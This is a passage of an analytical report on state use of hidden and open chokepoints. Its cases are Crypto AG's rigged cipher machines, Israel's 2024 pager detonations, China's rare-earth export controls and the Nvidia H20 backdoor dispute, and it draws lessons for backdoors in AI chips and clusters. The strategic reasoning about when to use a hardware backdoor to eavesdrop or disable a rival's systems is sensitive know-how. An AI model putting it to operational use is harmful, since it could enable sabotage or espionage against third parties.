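| Egypt | Found the same weakness in 1976 and complained again in 1978 | Accepted two fixes, then bought from an Austrian firm that the BND controlled; cancelled or suspended its Crypto contracts in the 1990s |
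| Argentina | Its navy found a weakness in 1979; it suspected the machines again after the Falklands War of 1982 | Accepted a fix, then an explanation, and kept buying; cancelled or suspended contracts in the 1990s |
| Chile | Complained that the ciphers were weak | Threatened to buy from a competitor, then accepted a special version |
| Iraq | No specific complaint on record | Largely stopped buying by the late 1980s because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production |
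| Saudi Arabia, Indonesia | Press reports in the 1990s | Cancelled or suspended contracts |
| Iran | American statements about Libya in 1986 | Arrested a salesman in 1992, then resumed buying almost immediately |

Of Crypto AG's customers, Argentina had the best reason to leave. After losing the Falklands War, it concluded that the company's equipment had exposed its messages, and it summoned the chief cryptographer, Kjell-Ove Widman, who was secretly working for the CIA and the BND. Widman told the Argentines that the weak point was an old voice scrambler and that their main machines were unbreakable, and they believed him. The CIA history credits the Reagan administration with helping Britain read the messages, but according to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help and the Dutch navy supplied the method.

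Widman's explanation worked partly because the owners had prepared for such conversations. According to the BND history, a weakened cipher had to pass the usual statistical tests, and the flaw had to look like human error to anyone who found it. A customer who discovered a weakness therefore still had to decide whether it was sabotage or poor engineering, and the company was always ready to sell a repair.

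The most public lapse came from the White House. In April 1986, a bomb in a West Berlin disco popular with American soldiers killed two of them and a Turkish woman. Ten days later, President Reagan announced air strikes on Libya. To justify them, he described what Libya's embassy in East Berlin had told Tripoli before and after the attack, including a report on "the great success of their mission". Listeners could infer that the Americans had read Libyan diplomatic messages. Iran, which also used Crypto machines, knew that Libya used them and questioned the company's salesman Hans Bühler at length that year, but it kept buying from the company.

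Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992 and held him for nine months. Miller treats the arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. Crypto Museum reports that the CIA later came to believe that Iran had probably taken him to trade for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over a political murder, and that Iran never mentioned rigged machines. If that is right, the worst crisis in the operation's history had little to do with how the Americans had used the intelligence, and Iran's return as a customer is less surprising.

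The BND secretly paid the $1 million that Iran demanded, after the US government refused to contribute. Bühler, who had known nothing about the real owners, came home convinced that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. The company dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the press. Swiss television broadcast the allegations in 1994, and in 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* named an NSA official who had advised the company. At least six governments cancelled or suspended their contracts.

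The two owners reacted differently to the risk of exposure. The Germans feared outrage in Europe if their neighbours learned that the BND had helped to spy on them, and they sold their shares to the CIA, which continued the operation. Dobson (2020) notes in *Operation Rubicon* that German intelligence chiefs had repeatedly voiced moral qualms about the operation while pressing ahead with it. The damage from exposure evidently depends on who holds the channel as well as on the channel itself, and a state with close neighbours among its targets has more to lose.

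### What the Swiss knew

GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, describes two chances Switzerland had to settle the allegations about Crypto AG. In 1977, the company's former head of research correctly told the federal police that American and German agencies owned the firm and had it put deliberate weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and it recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later, the office reported that it had found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and its manual but could neither prove nor conclusively disprove the allegation.

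The police tried again in 1994, when they questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two had first-hand knowledge of manipulation to report, and in their final report in May 1995 the police admitted that they had not discovered who owned the firm. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence owned the company and that some exported machines were weak. It wanted to read the messages too, and it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind Crypto AG. In 1997, at the company's request, the police sent it a letter summarizing their inconclusive investigation.

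No Swiss defence minister heard about the operation until 2019. The committee found that the intelligence service could lawfully share the operation with the Americans, but that it should have told its ministers, and that Switzerland bore part of the responsibility. Switzerland had also benefited from the eavesdropping, which committee member Philippe Bauer, quoted by Swissinfo, called a service to the country, especially when Libya held Swiss hostages.

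The 2020 disclosure did very little harm to the CIA, because the agency had already sold the company, but it hurt the successor firms. The Swiss government suspended their general export licences and then postponed decisions on individual sales indefinitely, which the committee considered unjustified. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who had bought the international business, told Miller that he had dismissed the old allegations as rumours because so many governments were still customers. He assumed they had tested the machines and would have left if they had found anything, and each customer could have made the same assumption about the others.

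The committee also believed that Crypto AG had never sold weakened machines to Swiss authorities, because they could inspect and influence the designs, which was possible only with a domestic manufacturer. It concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. But buying from a domestic supplier did not guarantee security. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with further details, adds that another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to the federal government and to at least two private companies.

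### Why listening can go on

Crypto AG's owners used their backdoor thousands of times a year. Each use carried only a small risk of exposure, because reading a message leaves no damage to investigate and the reader can often benefit without doing anything that reveals the source. For example, when Carter knew how Tehran had reacted to an offer, he could make a better one, and the Iranians would have seen this as ordinary negotiation.

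A government that wants to act more openly can often wait until it has a second explanation for what it knows, such as an informer, a satellite photograph or a careless telephone call. Targets usually have several possible leaks to worry about. Argentina accepted that a voice scrambler was to blame because the scrambler was in fact insecure. Reagan gave up this protection to convince the public that Libya was guilty, since the most convincing evidence was the content of the messages. Stealth, the chance that a channel survives being used, is therefore partly the holder's choice, because using intelligence to guide a decision in private is much safer than using it to justify one in public.

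The length of the operation gives a rough idea of how high stealth can be. A channel with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting the 48 years from 1970 to 2018. With a 98 percent chance each year, it has about a 38 percent chance of lasting that long. Crypto AG's yearly chance was probably closer to 98 percent, but historians study the operation that lasted longest, and including shorter-lived ones would lower the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the individual customers who left while the company survived.

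Changes in the market hurt Crypto AG more than the leaks did. University mathematicians began to publish serious research on ciphers, which made hidden weaknesses harder to defend, and strong encryption became available in ordinary software. The company had its first year without a profit in 1987, and by the mid-1990s, according to the CIA history, only American money kept it in business. It still produced intelligence, because many governments, especially poorer ones, never got round to replacing their machines. More than a dozen countries were still using its products in 2020.

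### The pagers

Hezbollah's members carried pagers because the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had warned them that Israel could use mobile phones to track their movements (Fortune, 2024). Like Egypt when it left Crypto AG for an Austrian firm, Hezbollah switched from a channel it suspected to one its enemy controlled. A buyer in a hurry to change suppliers may be easier to deceive than one that keeps its current supplier.

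On 17 September 2024, pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Axios' *Israel didn't tell U.S. in advance about Hezbollah pager attack, officials said* (2024) reported at least nine dead, including a child, and 2,800 wounded, many of them members of Hezbollah. Naharnet's *Israel staged attack after Hezbollah members 'raised suspicions' over pagers* soon reported at least 12 dead, including two children. On 18 September, Hezbollah's hand-held radios also exploded, some at funerals for people killed the day before. Lebanese authorities counted around 40 dead and more than 3,000 injured over the two days. Many survivors lost eyes or fingers. Israel declined to comment at first, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged in November that he had approved the operation.

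Legal criticism began within days. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Security Council that it was unlawful to attack thousands of people at once without knowing who held each device or who was nearby. Other critics cited a treaty that Israel has joined, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which forbids explosive devices made to look like harmless portable objects. Defenders replied that Hezbollah had issued the pagers to its own people for its own communications, which made the attack more selective than an air strike on a city would have been. That argument is relevant to whether the civilian harm was proportionate, but not to the treaty objection, which concerns the kind of device. It is also weaker for the members of Hezbollah who had civilian jobs.

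### Was Israel forced to act early?

The day after the first explosions, Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) cited three US officials who said Israel had acted because it feared discovery. It also quoted an American official who called the situation "a use it or lose it moment". Al-Monitor had reported something similar. Ynetnews' *Hezbollah suspicion prompts Israel to rush Lebanon pager attack, report says* summarizes its account, in which two Hezbollah members had questioned the pagers and Israel decided at the last minute. According to JNS, Al-Monitor also said that Israel had meant to save the attack until just before a full-scale war.

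The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* summarizes a later, more precise *New York Times* account. On 11 September, Israel discovered that some of the devices had gone to Iran for inspection. Netanyahu met his security chiefs on 16 September to decide whether to detonate the pagers or lose the chance, and they exploded the next day.

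Only three of the reports on this story are independent, and all three rely on unnamed people. JNS and Naharnet repeat what others had found. The American official cited by Axios was passing on the reasoning that Israel had given Washington. The four people who described the choice on 16 September were Israeli security officials. They had a motive to stress urgency, since Israel's defence minister had telephoned his American counterpart only minutes before the explosions, and a lack of time would excuse Israel for not consulting its ally.

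Israel may also have had other reasons to act that week. By August, military intelligence chiefs and the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, were already urging a short campaign against Hezbollah. At about the time of the 16 September meeting, the security cabinet made the return of residents to northern Israel an official aim of the war. Fear of discovery very probably affected the date, because three newsrooms heard about it separately and the explanations are consistent. It is much less certain that Hezbollah or Iran was about to find anything.

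The reported decision matches the timing model, in which lower persistence means a lower threshold. Two men's suspicions or a parcel sent to a laboratory may be enough to make the holder act, even if it doesn't know that the target has found something. The target may not know that its inspection had this effect.

The model leaves out how using one channel can lower the persistence of another, as happened on the second day. After the pagers exploded, nobody in Hezbollah could trust any other device from a similar source, so the radios were nearly worthless as a weapon unless Israel used them quickly. A state with several routes into a rival's equipment should expect to lose most of them together, and may be tempted to use them all at once.

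### What the explosions achieved

The attack disabled a significant part of Hezbollah's command system, according to Axios, and put many experienced members in hospital. Israel quickly followed with a massive bombing campaign on 23 September, killed Nasrallah on 27 September and sent ground troops into Lebanon a few days later. Hezbollah had promised to keep fighting until Israel stopped its war in Gaza, but at the end of November it accepted a ceasefire without that condition.

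The pagers were responsible for only part of this. Israel found Nasrallah through other intelligence and killed him with bombs. The explosions seem to have left Hezbollah unable to communicate normally for a short period, which Israel was ready to exploit. If Israel had stopped on 18 September, Hezbollah could have bought new equipment and appointed new commanders.

Israel's single use of the pagers helped it win a campaign but did not end the conflict. Hezbollah survived the war, though much weaker, and in 2025 its leaders were still refusing to give up their remaining weapons while Israel continued to bomb Lebanon despite the ceasefire.

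Hezbollah gave up its pagers and reportedly relied more on couriers and its own wired telephones, which are slower but harder to tamper with from a distance. Iran's Revolutionary Guards told their members to stop using communication devices while technicians inspected them. Lebanon's aviation authority banned pagers and hand-held radios from flights, and some foreign airlines did the same. These precautions were quick and easy, and they closed the channel completely. Israel lost little trade, because it had reportedly sold the devices through front companies that existed only for the operation. Real manufacturers, including the Taiwanese firm whose brand was on the pagers, had to explain themselves to the police and the press.

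### The price of turning from listening to destroying

Crypto AG contradicts the claim that a hidden channel works only once, while the Hezbollah pagers confirm it. The difference is that Crypto AG's channel served for eavesdropping and the pagers' for detonation. The clearest evidence for this distinction is that Israel may have used the same radios for both. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had had the radios since 2015, and that for nine years Israel used them only to eavesdrop while keeping the option of detonating them.

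A holder in that position who destroys the equipment gives up all the intelligence it would otherwise have collected. Suppose the listening is worth one unit a year, the channel has a 98 percent chance of surviving each year, and the discount rate is 0.9, as before. The listening is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 8.5 units, and blowing up the equipment makes sense only if it is worth more than that. If the target sends a device for inspection and the yearly chance of survival falls to 20 percent, the listening is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.2), or about 1.2 units. The attack is no more useful than before, but the intelligence lost by attacking is worth about 85 percent less.

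An enemy has a good reason to leave a target's equipment working as long as the target trusts it. The CIA never had to choose between leaving Crypto AG's machines working and using them to attack, because a weakened cipher could not hurt anyone directly. When Iran arrested Bühler, the Americans feared losing the channel, but the most harm they could do with it was to keep reading messages.

### Where AI clusters differ

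Crypto AG had dozens of customers, most of them minor. When Egypt or Argentina became difficult, the owners could offer a new cipher or accept the loss, and they would still get intelligence from the others. A backdoor into a rival's AI clusters would have one main target. If that target left, most of the strategic value would be lost, and the supplier's other customers, many of them friendly, could still take offence.

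The target of a backdoor in AI hardware would also be more capable than most of Crypto AG's customers. The company fooled governments that had few cryptographers, and even Switzerland, which had an accurate tip and a suspect machine to examine, could not prove that the machines were rigged. The Soviet Union and China protected themselves by not buying them. A state that leads in AI is more like those two than like the company's usual customers. China is already suspicious, and in 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip.

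AI hardware also differs from cipher machines in how information would reach a spy. Crypto AG's customers broadcast their own messages, so the Americans never needed the machines to send them anything. The most valuable information in an AI cluster, such as the model under training, can stay inside it. A spy would have to get it out, and every transfer would give the defender something to detect. Stealth of 98 percent a year is plausible for a weakened cipher but may be far too high an estimate for a data centre whose operators watch its outgoing traffic.

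Because AI chips are scarce, the owner of a cluster who suspected a backdoor would probably isolate the machines and keep running them, much as many governments kept their Crypto devices after years of bad publicity. Hezbollah, by contrast, could discard its pagers in an afternoon and use couriers instead. A backdoor in the chips might therefore survive suspicion for longer than the one in the pagers did. If someone permanently disabled the chips, the owner would also need far longer to recover.

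Disabling a cluster need not injure anyone, so the strongest moral and legal objections to the pager attack would not apply, though some would remain if hospitals or power companies depend on the same machines. But the pagers were effective partly because Hezbollah could not heal the wounded or quickly replace experienced commanders, whereas engineers can sometimes restart a computer the same day. Israel also had aircraft ready to exploit the confusion. A government that shut down a rival's training run would gain only the time until the machines came back, unless it had prepared some other action for those days or weeks.

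## China's rare-earth cut-offs of 2010 and 2025

Israel lost its access to Hezbollah's pagers after using it once. A state that openly uses a chokepoint could also lose it after one use if customers quickly found another supplier. China has restricted rare-earth exports, apparently for political ends, to Japan in 2010, to the whole world in 2025 and to Japan again in 2026, so its record shows how much leverage a chokepoint retains after it is used.

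Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, most of them fairly common in the earth's crust. The most valuable go into the strong permanent magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles. These magnets are mostly iron and two "light" rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium. Makers add a little dysprosium or terbium, which are "heavy" rare earths, to magnets that must work at high temperatures. Ores contain these elements mixed together, and separating them can take hundreds of chemical stages.

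### The trawler and the halt

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese patrol boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan released the crew on 13 September but kept the captain, and on 19 September it extended his detention. Two days later, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped. According to Axelrod and Iliev, China controlled 97 percent of world rare-earth exports at the time, and Japan bought half of that supply.

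Japan freed the captain on 25 September, according to *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank. Customs offices began to clear some shipments a few days later, but trade with Japan took about two months to return to normal.

Nobody can say how much the rare-earth cut-off contributed to that quick result, because China was also applying other kinds of pressure. It had broken off ministerial exchanges, discouraged tourists from visiting Japan, shut Japanese companies out of public contracts and detained four Japanese citizens. The detainees may have worried Tokyo at least as much as the cut-off did.

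### Did China order an embargo?

Beijing has always denied ordering a ban. Some scholars think the story is exaggerated, and several articles question it, including East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013). Sceptics point out that China had sharply reduced its export quota in July 2010, two months before the collision, partly to limit pollution and partly to keep material for its own manufacturers. The smaller quota would have caused shortages even without a ban, and Japanese trade statistics for that autumn show no obvious break.

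Wang and colleagues reply that those statistics are too coarse to settle the matter. The figures combine cheap elements with expensive ones, and monthly totals by value can hide a fall in tonnage when prices are rising. When the Japanese government surveyed the industry in late September, all 31 firms that traded in rare earths reported new obstacles. An executive in China said customs officials had told his company to stop exporting until the 29th. Traders had not expected anyone to exhaust the quota before late October, and even exporters with plenty of quota left were holding back. China's commerce minister implicitly acknowledged a pause at the time by suggesting that companies might be holding back out of patriotism, and in 2012 the *People's Daily* acknowledged that China had halted shipments.

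This is strong evidence of a deliberate halt in the last ten days of September. The evidence is weaker for October and November, when delays also affected some American and European buyers, whose governments had no part in the dispute. The smaller quota may explain much of the delay in those months. Wang and colleagues think China improvised the halt, using an issue the two governments had been arguing about only weeks before.

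### The verdict of 2014

Axelrod and Iliev's judgement that China acted too early assumes that the halt was deliberate. China's position had high persistence, because other countries had willingly closed their own mines and bought cheaper Chinese material. It had low stealth, because the timing revealed the motive that Beijing would not admit. That combination favours waiting, and they doubted that the dispute over a trawler captain was more important than the disputes likely to follow. They concluded that by using the chokepoint so early, China had lost the ability to coerce anyone in the same way again, because importers had taken effective steps to end their total dependence.

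This was a reasonable conclusion in 2014. Japanese officials had begun talks with Mongolia about new mines by 3 October 2010. The next year JOGMEC, Japan's state agency for securing fuel and metals, put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that produces rare earths at home and in Malaysia. Japanese companies also built up stockpiles and learned to use less dysprosium. Japan's total demand for rare earths fell 30 percent below its 2010 level, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization and won the final appeal in August 2014.

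High prices also encouraged new producers for a time. *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction* (Castilloux, 2025) reports that prices barely moved at first, then began to climb about three months after the halt. Dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, and no later rise has matched that peak. Almost any deposit would be worth mining at that price, but only if investors expected it to last.

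### Where the diversification stopped

When trade resumed in November 2010, Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010) asked whether the resumption would lull rich countries back into dependence. Outside Japan, it mostly did. Until 2025, the Mountain Pass mine in California sent ore to China for processing, and the United States had no capacity to make the most common kind of rare-earth magnet.

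Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, considers Japan the most successful country outside China at diversifying, but even Japan has only partly escaped its dependence on Chinese rare earths. It must have bought very little elsewhere in 2010, when China held 97 percent of world exports. Estimates of China's current share of the country's rare-earth imports range from 60 to 70 percent (RSIS, a Singaporean research institute, 2026) to about 80 percent (Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions*), and almost all of Japan's heavy rare earths still come from China.

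The IEA's figures for the four main magnet elements show where buyers made progress and where they did not:

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of demand outside China in 2035 that existing producers there could meet, including planned expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | about 50% |
| Refining | 91% | about 25% |
| Magnets | 94% | well below 20% |

China made only about half of the world's magnets of this type in 2005. Over the past decade its share of mining has fallen, but its share of the later stages of production has grown. A country with its own mine therefore gains little independence if it has to send the ore to China for processing.

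Processing stayed in China partly because of cost. For critical minerals in general, the IEA estimates that a refinery outside the dominant country costs 20 to over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Tax widens the gap, because a magnet maker in China can reclaim 13 percent value-added tax when it exports magnets, while a foreign competitor that buys Chinese raw materials pays a price that includes the tax.

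Skill and equipment are also scarce. Few companies outside China build the machinery, and some of it takes years to arrive. Only one of them supplies the equipment for an important process that makes magnets more heat-resistant, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. China can also lengthen the time its customers need to replace its supply. It has restricted exports of its processing technology since at least 2002, and it can discourage competitors by raising its production quotas, as it did in 2023 and 2024, when the extra supply helped push down prices and hurt projects elsewhere.

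Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1 percent. Carmakers as a group could easily have afforded a second source. But a company that paid extra for one in the years between the cut-offs would have borne the cost alone while its competitors kept buying from China.

### The controls of 2025

Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit a hub. In 2010 China had to rely on customs instructions that it would not acknowledge. By 2025 it had an export control law and detailed rules for dual-use goods, and only two state-backed groups could receive mining quotas.

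In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and Asia ran short of magnets, and several suspended production lines. British imports of permanent magnets fell from more than 100 tonnes in June 2024 to 59 tonnes in June 2025.

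China then began granting licences. Magnet shipments to the United States were back at their 2024 average by July, and China's total rare-earth exports for the year reached a record 62,585 tonnes. According to Sanderson, the most important feature of the April controls is that China kept selling finished magnets while holding back the heavy elements that foreign magnet makers need.

He also offers a less political explanation, that China may have imposed the controls partly to keep scarce material at home. China imports most of its heavy rare earths from Myanmar, where fighting had cut March shipments by 89 percent from a year earlier. This would help explain why China later suspended other controls but never these.

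The licences also gave China a panopticon effect. Applicants must say who will use the material and for what, and German carmakers had to promise with every batch of magnets that none would be used for military purposes. As a result, Chinese officials have details about Western supply chains that many Western companies and governments lack.

On 9 October 2025, China announced much broader controls that added five elements and covered equipment and technology for every stage of production. Foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence to trade certain goods between other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would have put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

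### What the threat bought

The United States made concessions after both rounds. In May 2025 it cut its tariffs on most Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that autumn, the White House halved a 20 percent tariff linked to the fentanyl trade. It also suspended for one year its port fees on Chinese ships and a rule that extended American export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, along with some of its own tariffs and sanctions, but kept the April licence requirements.

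Sanderson thinks the rare-earth controls probably influenced the tariff cuts. His caution is justified, because American importers and investors also wanted lower tariffs. The October controls are a purer case of a threat, since China received its concessions under the truce without enforcing the controls. The threat was credible because the factory stoppages in spring had shown how much damage even a partial restriction could do.

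The truce still held at the start of December 2026, though only on a short extension. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), and Washington also formalized the extension. A proposed package of tariff cuts remained unfinished after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. China also extended to 27 January its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still refuses to sell dual-use goods to the American military (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

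The April licences remained in force, and China has varied the flow of magnets even during the truce. Its magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026)), but less went to the United States. In August, just before a summit in Washington, American buyers received 512 tonnes, 20 percent less than in July (MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026)).

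### Japan for a second time

Japan is the fairest test of the 2014 verdict, because it was the target in 2010 and had done the most to prepare. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan would help defend Taiwan. China began withholding heavy rare earths in December, and in January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. In February it applied the ban to 20 Japanese companies and put 20 more on a watch list.

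Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 82 percent less than a year earlier, and none came from China in four of those six months. *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents these Japanese government figures as proof that Japan cannot do without China. That conclusion serves China's interests, but it is hard to dispute for dysprosium.

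The preparations helped. Mining Weekly's *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat* (2026) reported in May that stockpiles built since 2010 were cushioning Japanese companies and that finished magnets were still arriving in normal quantities. The electronics manufacturer TDK expected no major impact. But by July, company filings showed the shortage spreading into the wider economy, according to Sugiyama and Suzuki's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026), and China's magnet shipments to Japan that month were 52 percent lower than a year earlier.

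In 2010 Japan gave way within four days of the halt. This time China was still restricting supplies nine months after it started, so it had presumably not got what it wanted. Diversification may partly explain why, but China's demand was also harder to meet, since a government can release a fishing captain far more easily than it can take back a statement about Taiwan.

### Supply outside China in 2026

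The second round of controls has produced a larger response than the first. The US government has committed almost $3 billion to rare-earth companies since 2025. Companies have announced or started work on American capacity to make up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030. The country now imports about 3,000 tonnes a year. In 2025 Lynas became the first company to separate heavy rare earths commercially outside China. In March 2026 it agreed to supply Japan with 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium at a minimum price of $110 a kilogram, which protects Lynas if China lowers prices again.

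Actual output is growing more slowly. The IEA found that the concentration of rare-earth refining fell only modestly in 2025, and that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. It expects meeting demand outside China without Chinese supply to take around $60 billion of investment over ten years. Announced magnet factories often depend on heavy rare earths that only China and a few small plants can refine, so many of these factories may still need Chinese licences after they open.

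### Why the chokepoint survived

Axelrod and Iliev correctly predicted that buyers would react, but they overestimated how much the reaction would achieve. They reasoned that the chokepoint would not survive being used because everyone could see China using it. That reasoning is sound for a software flaw, because a target that knows about the flaw can usually fix it. Japan, however, knew in September 2010 that it depended on China for rare earths and still had not solved that problem in 2026.

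Whether a state can reuse a public chokepoint depends on how long buyers need to replace the supplier. If they need *R* years, the chance that the chokepoint survives a year in which the state uses it is very roughly 1 − 1/*R*. For the medical masks of 2020, which American factories replaced within a year, that chance is about zero. For a product that takes ten years to replace, it is about 90 percent.

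This lowers the stakes at which use is worthwhile. In the invented example of a backdoor that worked only once, the holder did best to wait for stakes of 16, and the backdoor was worth 18.6. If a single use instead lowers the capability's chance of surviving the year from 95 to 90 percent, the best threshold falls to 4 and the value rises to about 57. A state with such a chokepoint would do best to use it in fairly ordinary disputes, which is close to what China has done.

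In the calculation, a chokepoint is either intact or gone, but buyers replace a supplier gradually, starting with whatever is easiest to replace. China's hold on light rare earths is already weaker than its hold on heavy ones, and each new restriction makes investors more willing to finance alternatives. Between 2010 and 2025, China also consolidated the industry, wrote the laws and expanded its lead in magnets. If it had done nothing, the chokepoint might have been much weaker by 2025.

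### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips, like refined rare earths, are slow to replace. Only a few companies have the skill and machinery to make them, and a country that masters one stage of production still depends on foreigners for the others. This suggests that a government could refuse to sell chips more than once and still have leverage. How long the leverage lasts depends on whether the buyer pays for alternatives between cut-offs, which most of China's rare-earth customers did not do after 2010.

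A refusal to sell chips would take effect more slowly than a refusal to sell magnets. A car factory uses up its magnets every day and may have to stop within weeks, but installed chips keep running. Solar panels, which Wang and colleagues mention, likewise keep producing power after trade stops, although the buyer cannot add more. To stop the chips at once, the seller's government would need a vendor channel such as a backdoor.

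But a backdoor would lack the features that made rare earths useful in bargaining. China could announce its controls, demonstrate them for a few weeks, relax them one licence at a time and offer to suspend the rest in return for lower tariffs. The United States could check that the magnets were arriving. The target of a backdoor could not verify a government's promise not to use it, and would want to close the backdoor regardless.

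A long replacement time also protects a backdoor much less than it protects a chokepoint, because a buyer that needed ten years to replace its chip supplier could still disconnect the machines from outside networks within days.

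## Nvidia's chips in China and the backdoor accusation

China was the seller in the rare-earth disputes, but it is the buyer in AI chips and has faced open American export bans since 2018. In July 2025 its internet regulator also accused Nvidia of selling it chips that might contain a backdoor, and Chinese purchases of Nvidia's better chips soon collapsed. A suspected backdoor should cause this kind of decoupling, but China also had other reasons to stop buying, most of which predated the accusation.

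### From ZTE to the controls of 2022

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because the firm had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, so Washington was able to halt its main operations within a month without any hidden access to its equipment. After President Trump intervened, the department lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine and a new board.

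A year later the department put Huawei, a much larger Chinese firm, on an export blacklist. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and Huawei lost its main manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, as a result. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and in 2023 released a smartphone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary on the loss of the Chinese chip market, treats that phone as proof that Huawei had recovered from the ban. Huawei was also developing the Ascend line of AI chips, which became Nvidia's main competition in China.

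In October 2022 the Biden administration extended export restrictions from single companies to all of China, barring sales of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment needed to make them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and when Washington tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed another, the H20. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of H20s to Chinese customers and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from them in 2024.

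### The accusation against the H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a few months after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released AI models almost as good as the leading American ones. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. Wang and Delach write in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a Georgetown University study of Chinese commentary, that the halt came without warning and exposed Chinese firms that had built their systems around the chip. In July the administration agreed to license the H20 again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

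On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. In its public notice, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to submit documents, but it published no test of an H20 and identified no hidden function in one. Its stated grounds concern what someone could build or what Congress might require, and are not evidence about the chips already in Chinese data centres.

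Nvidia denied the accusation immediately, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply. He wrote that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states would eventually exploit them. He was addressing Washington as much as Beijing, because the lawmakers' proposals also worried Nvidia.

Nvidia's denial is credible because it sells to almost every country that builds AI data centres and would risk all of those sales if someone found a backdoor. But Nvidia might not know about a backdoor that an intelligence agency had arranged, and Reber's assurance barely covers ordinary vendor channels, such as updates that a government could force the company to send.

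Wang and Delach report that in August the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, in effect asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof of security. Nobody could easily supply that proof. Swiss army specialists could not determine whether a Crypto AG cipher machine was secure, even with the machine in their hands. For an H20, Nvidia would have to show that none of the chip's tens of billions of transistors does anything unwelcome.

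Citing security, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it. In September 2025 the authorities reportedly also told large internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China. Later that autumn they reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money.

### The H200, allowed and held back

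On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, though two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Washington collects its share as a tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China. Rules issued in January 2026 also required an outside laboratory to test the chips and capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers.

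Beijing responded slowly and inconsistently. Early in 2026 it authorized three of China's largest internet companies, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy 400,000 H200s, and considered requiring every buyer to also take a quota of domestic chips. No purchase orders followed, and in February the US State Department held up the licences by asking for tighter terms. By May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Brookings reports that Nvidia had not yet sold them any H200s, because the Chinese authorities would not let them buy.

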